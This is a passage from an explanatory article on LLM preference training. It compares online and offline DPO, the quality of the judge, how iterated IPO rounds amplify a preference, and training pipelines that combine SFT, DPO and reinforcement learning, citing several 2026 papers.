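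The judge's quality matters more than its size alone. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares two judges with about half a billion parameters each, one fine-tuned on a small amount of preference data and the other a dedicated reward model. Online training was substantially worse with the fine-tuned judge.

Repeated rounds of training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and the policy starts at 50% for each. With IPO at β = 0.1, the best policy after one round produces A 73% of the time. If each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next, A reaches 95% after three rounds and 99% after five. If the developer keeps the original reference model, A stays at 73%.

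*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that such loops can collapse onto a few responses, or keep switching between them if preferences form a cycle. Both problems come from combining aggressive updates with heavy reliance on the policy's own samples. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee convergence, and reports similar behaviour in DPO.

### Where offline DPO still makes sense

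The strongest argument for offline DPO is that a developer can generate and check all the data once, then reuse it to compare settings. This saves the most when each response takes a lot of time and computation to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent for long research tasks, in which a single attempt can involve many searches. It uses offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs of attempts to avoid running new ones during training.

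Offline DPO can also be easier to get working. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which specialised a small model in statistics, tried GRPO first but found it unstable and complex, and got better results after switching to DPO. This is one small project, and a better-tuned GRPO run might have worked. But Lanchantin and colleagues also saw online DPO runs diverge suddenly, and had to change the optimiser's settings to make this rarer.

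Offline DPO is a reasonable choice when the pairs resemble the policy's own responses, when no good judge is available, or when a small loss in quality is acceptable. On Ivison and colleagues' benchmarks, a developer with a poor dataset would have gained far more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

Developers can combine the methods. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on maths problems, the same order as in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. DPO can teach general preferences with relatively little compute before the more compute-intensive reinforcement learning stage, and Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that a DPO policy could improve further with training on fresh samples.

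Other recent models skip DPO. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that goes straight from SFT to 200 steps of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same choice for Mellum 2. A program could check the answer to every prompt in the model's reinforcement learning data, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have dominated training.
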